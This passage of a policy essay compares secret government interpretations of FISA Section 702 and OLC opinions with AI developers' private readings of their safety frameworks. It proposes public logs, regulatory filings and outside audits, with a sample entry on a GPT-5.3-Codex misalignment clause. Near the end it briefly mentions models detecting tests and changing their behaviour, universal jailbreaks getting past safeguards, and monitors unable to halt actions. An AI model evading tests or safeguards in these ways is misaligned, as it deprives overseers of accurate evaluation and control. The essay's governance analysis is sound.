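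The 2024 dispute is almost the reverse of the one over "relevant". In 2006 the government secretly gave a limiting word a very broad meaning, whereas in 2024 Congress publicly passed a broad definition and officials promised to apply it narrowly. The 2024 approach is less deceptive because anyone could read the power that Congress was granting. But it is less stable than a narrow statute, since a later administration could use the whole definition without going back to Congress.

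The 2023 releases improved the debate. Critics could see that the amendment would undo a ruling against the government, and Wyden could attack its wording instead of hinting at a reading he was forbidden to describe. But critics could not find out what the change was for. In a May 2024 letter published by the Brennan Center (2024), a group of organisations asked the government to declassify only the type of provider, and warned that the definition would probably remain dangerous without that disclosure.

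That same month, the Senate Intelligence Committee unanimously approved a narrower version, as The Record reported. Restore the Fourth, a privacy group, wrote in *Scope of FISA Sec 702 ECSP Provision Narrowed but Remains Classified* that the version's scope was still secret. A business would have learned that the law had become narrower, but not whether the law still covered it.

A bill to narrow the definition was pending again in 2026, so Congress had apparently never enacted a lasting fix. The whole definition then lapsed on 12 June 2026, when the part of FISA that contains Section 702 expired because Congress had not agreed on a renewal. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the old provisions still apply to directives issued before that date. Companies can still challenge those directives in the FISC, and collection can continue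 until 17 March 2027.

What happens next depends on how Congress renews Section 702. One House bill would extend it unchanged, which would presumably bring the wide definition back. In November some senators hoped to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted to finish before the newly elected Congress met, because he expected it to pass "a very different 702". Wyden opposed any quick renewal without major reforms, and said he had never felt so close to achieving them, in an interview for *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026).

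### The opinion that did not come out

The collection now rests on an opinion that the FISC issued on 17 March 2026. According to Starks (2026), in *Senators, rights groups say Trump administration breaking law*, the judge objected to filtering tools that intelligence analysts used on messages they had already collected. Searching those messages for information about an American counts as a "query", and extra protections apply. The judge reportedly thought that some uses of the filters were queries too, although the agencies had not treated them that way. If this account is right, an agency had again avoided a safeguard by reading a technical word narrowly, as the NSA had with "archived" data before 2009.

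Wyden tried to get the opinion released before the Senate voted on renewal. On 30 April he agreed to support a 45-day extension of Section 702, and in return the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee wrote that they expected publication within 15 days, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). The administration did not publish the opinion in that time. Wyden then described the court's findings in a classified letter and urged his colleagues to read it in the Senate's secure rooms (Wyden, 2026). Senators had read about the telephone records programme in much the same way in 2010.

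The legal deadline also passed. Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff put it at 13 September, 180 days after the court issued the opinion. The statute counts the 180 days from the start of the director's review, so the government might have claimed a little more time. But the committee leaders wrote in their letter that the review was already under way on 30 April, which would make 27 October the latest possible deadline. On 24 November, EPIC, a privacy group, sued for the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act.

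The director could have lawfully withheld the opinion by issuing a waiver and publishing the attorney general's summary, but does not appear to have done so. As a result, the public knows about the interpretation only from senators' warnings and press reports, though Congress may soon have to accept or reject it. Members of Congress are in a better position than in 2011 because they know the opinion exists and can cite a law under which it should be public, but it still has not been released.

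### The lawyers whom the duty does not cover

The publication duty applies to two courts. It does not apply to OLC, whose promise to publish significant opinions is only its own policy.

In January 2010, the Justice Department's inspector general revealed that the department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) had just written an opinion on telephone records. OLC concluded that the FBI could in some circumstances obtain records that telephone companies handed over voluntarily, without legal process or an emergency. The Electronic Frontier Foundation sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act, testing how far the Act could force the release of such opinions.

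In January 2014, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *Electronic Frontier Foundation v. Department of Justice*. It held that the department could withhold the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) opinion because the opinion was confidential advice given before a decision. Agencies have to disclose their "working law", the rules they actually apply, but the FBI had not adopted OLC's reasoning as its own policy, and OLC had no authority to make policy for the FBI. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

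The distinction supports OLC's case for keeping its advice confidential, but it is hard to reconcile with the office's description of that advice as "controlling". It also shields the most worrying kind of opinion, one that tells an agency it may do something. The agency still has to decide whether to act, so the government can call the opinion mere advice, and the public cannot read what the agency believes it is allowed to do.

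Other groups asked for systematic publication. The watchdog Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington argued that the Act's requirement to publish final opinions and adopted interpretations covered all of OLC's formal written opinions. The same appeals court rejected that argument in 2019, partly because the EFF case had shown that at least some of those opinions were exempt. In 2020 a trial judge let another group pursue a narrower claim about opinions that settle disputes between agencies, in which OLC's answer looks more like a ruling.

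Older records are a little easier to obtain. Since 2016, agencies have been unable to use the exemption for internal deliberations to withhold records that are at least 25 years old. John Yoo's surveillance opinion of 2 November 2001 reached that age last month, though the government can still withhold any classified parts.

Several bills that would have gone further did not become law. Senator Tammy Duckworth's SUNLIGHT Act of 2020 and DOJ OLC Transparency Act of 2022 would have required OLC to publish its opinions, with exceptions. A 2008 bill would have required the attorney general to tell Congress about certain opinions that set aside or narrowed a statute.

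In June 2026 two Republican committee chairs, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to replace the surveillance that Section 702 had allowed. OLC normally reviews executive orders for legality. If the president issued such an order, the controlling interpretation could come from OLC, whose opinions the government may keep secret, rather than from a court whose significant opinions it must publish.

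### Why the results were uneven

Publication worked best when someone outside the government already had a stake in how the law was interpreted. The company in the 2022 case objected without waiting for a declassified opinion, because it had received the directive and could go to court. The people whose messages analysts may have searched without the proper protections do not know that they are affected. Publication is nearly the only way for them to learn that there is anything to object to, so delay harms them much more.

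The duty also lets the party that may be embarrassed set the timetable. A deadline that ran from the date of the opinion would remove one argument, but it would not force a reluctant director to act. The civil liberties groups that wrote to congressional leaders in October proposed a stronger incentive, with Congress refusing any renewal of Section 702 while the administration withholds the opinion. Wyden had tried a weaker form in April. He agreed to the extension first, and in return received an expectation of publication from committee leaders who could not publish the opinion themselves.

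Congress also limited the duty to court opinions. It does not cover a Justice Department letter, a classified list of companies or an OLC opinion, even when these determine what officials will do. In the provider dispute, the published opinion explained the old definition, but the government's reading of the new definition was in the letter and the list.

More careful redaction would have helped even without a wider duty to publish. The government had good reason to hide the company's name, and perhaps some technical details. If it could have disclosed the type of service, landlords and wifi repairers would have known in 2024 whether the promise covered them, and Congress could have written a definition that matched that type.

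## How could AI developers' interpretations be disclosed?

The US government publishes some court interpretations of surveillance law because Congress requires it to, but no published proposal appears to ask AI developers to disclose how they interpret their own safety frameworks. The closest proposals would make developers list every change to a framework, tell regulators more about models used internally, or let outsiders check whether a company has kept its commitments.

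Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a three-part test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens that helps to rank these ideas. Outsiders must be able to see what an organisation does, make it justify itself, and impose consequences if the justification is poor. A note in a system card meets only the first part, while a regulator that can reject a reading could meet all three.

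### Five designs, from weakest to strongest

OpenAI used the weakest design, a note in the system card, for GPT-5.3-Codex. A note takes little work to write and reaches people who are already reading about the model. But the company decides whether to write one, and it comes out on release day, too late for anyone to contest an interpretation about internal use. People who read only the Preparedness Framework also won't see it.

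A dated public log would collect such notes in one place. Each entry would give the disputed words, the company's reading of them, and the date it adopted that reading. Old entries would stay up after the company changed its reading. The closest published proposal is the "enumeration duty" in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which covers changes to a framework's text. Developers would list each material change to a commitment and say whether it made the commitment stronger or weaker.

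Zhu traced 12 revisions of safety frameworks, eight of which came with some explanation from the developer. Those eight contained 392 material changes, and someone who read only the explanations could not have properly identified 252 (64 per cent) of them. Developers had mentioned the general kind of commitment that was changing for 134 of the 252, but had not mentioned the other 118 at all. Such a reader would have missed 70 per cent of the changes that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened one. Zhu used AI models for much of the coding and no second person checked it independently, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference appeared in seven of the eight revisions.

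The most reliable disclosure Zhu found was a marked-up copy of the text, which shows every altered word. A marked-up copy would not show a new interpretation, because the words stay the same. The company has to notice that it is interpreting the text and say so. One workable rule would require the company to disclose its interpretation whenever that interpretation lets it leave out a safeguard, or whenever its own staff disagree about what a clause means.

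With a confidential filing, the company would send the same entry to a regulator before relying on the reading. LawAI has recommended something close to this for California. Large developers would replace their current summaries about internal use with quarterly risk reports, which would include any conclusion by the developer that a model had reached, or would probably reach, a dangerous capability. They would also have 24 hours to tell the state if a risk rose well above the last reported level. LawAI objects that developers now submit only the assessments they choose to make, so a company can limit what the state learns by examining its internal use less thoroughly. A duty to file interpretations would have the same gap if the company alone decided when it had made an interpretation.

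Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose disclosures about capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance, some for the public and some for regulators. A developer's interpretation of its commitments would fit under governance. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that under SB 53, developers are already expected to review their risk assessments when they decide whether to use a model extensively inside the company. That review would be a natural deadline for filing the interpretation, because a regulator could then respond before the use began.

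An outside review would show a developer's interpretation of its commitments to someone who does not work for the company. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes reviews in which an independent firm checks whether a developer is following its own framework, without judging whether the framework is good enough. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to such reviews. Accountants, lawyers, security specialists or organisations that test AI models could carry them out, alone or together.

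Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that important commitments may be "open to interpretation", so a reviewer has to decide what they mean before checking compliance. The reviewer can grade each commitment as written, which takes little effort, but may never explain the interpretation behind the grade. Alternatively, the reviewer can translate each commitment into controls that are either in place or not. "Safeguards against misalignment" might become a requirement that monitoring can stop a model's action before the model completes it. Such a list of controls is in effect a written interpretation, and the company could publish it.

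The weakness is that the company may write the controls itself, or pay a firm to write them, and then pass a review against its own preferred reading. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting auditors set their own criteria instead of only checking the company's. The auditors would also see governance records and interview staff, so they could find out whether anyone had argued for a stricter reading.

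Homewood and colleagues also suggest requiring reviewers to flag commitments that need a clearer definition. Such a requirement might have prevented the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. An outside critic noticed the ambiguity in April 2025 by reading the framework, so a paid reviewer would have had a good chance of finding it before any model reached High in cybersecurity.

Some legislators want to make outside review compulsory. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes the FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026. Under the bill, organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce would assess large developers every six months to verify that the developers were reducing catastrophic risks. Because the assessment would concern risk reduction, a company could pass it and still have read its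 own framework in a way nobody expected.

The strongest design would let a regulator reject a company's reading. The company would then have to follow the stricter reading or openly amend its framework. No US regulator clearly has this power today, and the June executive order does not create it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the order's section on access to models does not authorise mandatory preclearance either. Rost cites American regulation of medical devices as an example of accountability that works. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, publishes summaries of its decisions, and can withdraw its authorisation. An AI regulator would have the stranger job of ruling on what a company's own promises mean.

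### How tax and securities officials answer questions in advance

Two US agencies already tell people how they interpret a rule before those people act on it. A taxpayer who is unsure how the law applies to a planned transaction can ask the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, for a private letter ruling. The taxpayer sets out the facts and a legal argument, and declares under penalty of perjury that the facts are true. The agency replies in writing, often after several months, and charges a fee that can reach tens of thousands of dollars.

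The agency once kept these letters from the public. Tax lawyers passed copies around, so only well-connected firms knew how officials read the law. The public-interest group Tax Analysts and Advocates sued for access, and in 1976 Congress required the agency to publish the letters with the secrets removed.

The taxpayer proposes what to black out, such as names, identifying details and trade secrets. The agency then sends the taxpayer the version it intends to publish, and the taxpayer can go to the Tax Court to seek more removals before it is published. The agency normally publishes the ruling within about three months of sending that version, but the taxpayer can ask for a delay if the transaction is unfinished. The ruling protects only the taxpayer who requested it, and only if the request described the facts accurately and completely. Nobody else can cite it as precedent, but tax advisers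 read the rulings closely to learn how the agency interprets the law.

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, has a less formal procedure. A company writes to the staff describing what it plans to do and why it believes this is lawful. The staff may reply that they would not recommend enforcement action if the company went ahead. This reply, called a no-action letter, does not bind the commissioners or a court, and investors can still sue. The Commission publishes the company's letter with the reply, so outsiders can read the company's legal argument. A company can ask the Commission to delay publishing both letters for up to 120 days.

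In both systems, companies usually ask before they act, because the answer gives them some protection. AI developers would have a similar reason to disclose their readings if regulators agreed to presume that a disclosed reading was made in good faith until the regulators objected to it. Similarly, for incident reports, LawAI proposes that the EU's AI Office presume good faith from companies that report everything.

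Redaction would work a little differently for AI frameworks than for tax rulings, which can hide who asked a question without hiding the question. Each framework has its own wording, so quoting one phrase would identify the company. This should rarely matter, because the framework is public and redaction needs to protect the evidence about the model, not the company's identity.

The tax agency also generally declines to rule on questions that depend mainly on facts. By that standard, an advance ruling could address whether a clause covers models without long-range autonomy, but not whether a particular model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. That phrase would therefore still need outside review.

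### A log entry for the misalignment clause

OpenAI could have written an entry like the one below before its staff began using GPT-5.3-Codex widely. The entry is invented, but its arguments come from the OpenAI framework and its facts from the model's system card. OpenAI has not said who adopted its reading or when, so the lines for those details describe what the company would have had to fill in.

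| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Text | The safeguard column for High in cybersecurity, which calls for High-standard protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" |
| Question | Does this cover every model rated High in cybersecurity, or only those that also have long-range autonomy? |
| Reading adopted | Only those that also have long-range autonomy. |
| Alternatives rejected | 1. It covers every High model in large-scale internal use. 2. It covers every such model, but OpenAI can comply by showing that the model cannot act alone. |
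| Reasons for | The framework describes the risk from a misaligned model as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. |
| Reasons against | The safeguard column contains no such condition. The framework also lists lack of autonomy as evidence of safety, which OpenAI would not need if these models were exempt. |
| Models affected | GPT-5.3-Codex, including early versions that staff use, and later High models. |
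| Evidence and limits | Proxy tests and expert judgement suggest that the model lacks long-range autonomy. OpenAI has no settled threshold for it. Current monitoring cannot stop an action in progress. |
| Decision-maker | Who recommended the reading, who approved it, and whether anyone disagreed. |
| Date | The day of the decision, which must come before large-scale internal use. |
| Review | When OpenAI has a better test of autonomy, or if a High model works alone for long periods. |

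OpenAI's actual note included the question, the interpretation and one reason for it. It left out the arguments against that interpretation, the second alternative, the decision-maker and the date. Adding the arguments against would probably help most, because a company that has to write them down can't easily overlook them. John Yoo overlooked one when he left the wartime provision out of his surveillance opinion.

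The review line adapts an idea from Brundage and colleagues that audit findings should state the assumptions they depend on and lapse when those assumptions fail. OpenAI would have had to re-examine this reading in July 2026, when its models spent a weekend breaking into Hugging Face.

A regulator that received the entry before the release could have asked:

- How many employees use the model, since when, and does OpenAI consider that "large-scale"?
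- Does any document from 2025 show that the drafters meant to limit the requirement to models with long-range autonomy?
- What test result would have counted as long-range autonomy, and did staff choose it before they ran the test?
- Why does uncertainty count towards a High rating in cybersecurity but not towards autonomy?
- How long would it take to build monitoring that can stop an action in progress?

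A draft from 2025 would have strongly supported OpenAI's account of its "intended meaning". Without one, the regulator could reasonably have treated the reading as new and asked the company to amend the text first. The question about test results matters just as much, because a company that sets no passing score in advance can describe almost any result as reassuring. Rost adds that recent models can detect tests and change their behaviour, so even a good answer would not have settled how the model behaves in normal use.

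Two government bodies, CAISI in the United States and the UK AI Security Institute, had access to the model before its release. There is no public sign that anyone asked whether the stamina CAISI observed affected the misalignment clause. If CAISI's testers had seen the log entry, they would have known that the model's stamina could help determine which safeguards OpenAI had to apply.

### Objections

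An entry that explains why a company has left out a safeguard also tells attackers that the safeguard is missing. This risk is real but fairly small compared with the risk from what companies already publish. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI reported that testers had found six complete "universal jailbreaks", methods that consistently got past one of its main safeguards. It confined the details that would help attackers to an internal report. A log could likewise publish the company's reading of its commitment and keep the details of the weakness confidential.

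If even the interpretation would reveal too much, filing it confidentially is safer than publishing it in a log, though this adds another organisation that could leak it. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They recommend tracking which files reviewers open and having reviewers read the most sensitive documents in secure rooms.

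Lawyers may also become less candid if they expect outsiders to read their advice. A log can avoid most of this problem by recording the company's position and reasons instead of the advice behind them, as companies already do when they file arguments in court. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer, but not the underlying facts or the company's decision. A company should still keep legal advice out of a regulatory filing, because in most US courts, a company that shows privileged documents to a regulator can no longer withhold them from other opponents.

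Privilege is a bigger problem for outside review. Homewood and colleagues count it as an advantage of hiring a law firm because it can protect the reviewers' findings from disclosure, but it could also keep those findings from the people the review was supposed to reassure. To reduce this risk, a company could use lawyers to prepare for a review and a different firm to conduct it. Engineers may also withhold information for fear of retaliation. Private interviews or anonymous surveys would help.

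Companies could also fill a log with uninformative entries, and Zhu's study gives good reason to expect this. Google DeepMind once had a threshold for AI that accelerated research substantially, with a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 rate as an example. It replaced this with a reference to "historical rates" and announced that its capability levels had been "sharpened". In Zhu's sample, longer explanations were not much better at identifying changes, but those with more separate items tended to identify more of them. Eight revisions are too few to be sure. Fixed fields should therefore make a log harder to pad, especially the field for arguments against the chosen reading. Outside review is better still, because a reviewer can compare an entry with the instructions staff actually followed.

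How much disclosure delays a company depends heavily on how the disclosure system is designed. The people who settled a question could write a log entry in a day, whereas a company waiting for advance approval might have to postpone a release for months. A regulator could reduce this delay by letting stricter readings take effect immediately and giving itself a short, fixed period to object to looser ones. If it did not respond in time, the company could go ahead, but the regulator could still challenge the reading later.

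A more serious problem with confidential filing is that a regulator that hears only from the company may accept weak readings, and the company can then tell the public that officials raised no objection. The FISC heard only from the government when it approved the collection of telephone records, and that approval lasted for years. Private reviewers may also be lenient to keep a large client. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and create a body to oversee auditors. These measures would make lenient auditors less likely, but they would not let the public see what a regulator has accepted.

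AI developers' interpretations could be published after a delay, and the tax agency's letters show that this can work. An AI regulator could publish each interpretation, along with the regulator's response, when the model goes on sale, or after a fixed period if the company only uses the model internally. Under this system, OpenAI's interpretation of the misalignment clause would still have become public on 5 February, but along with the regulator's questions and the company's answers.
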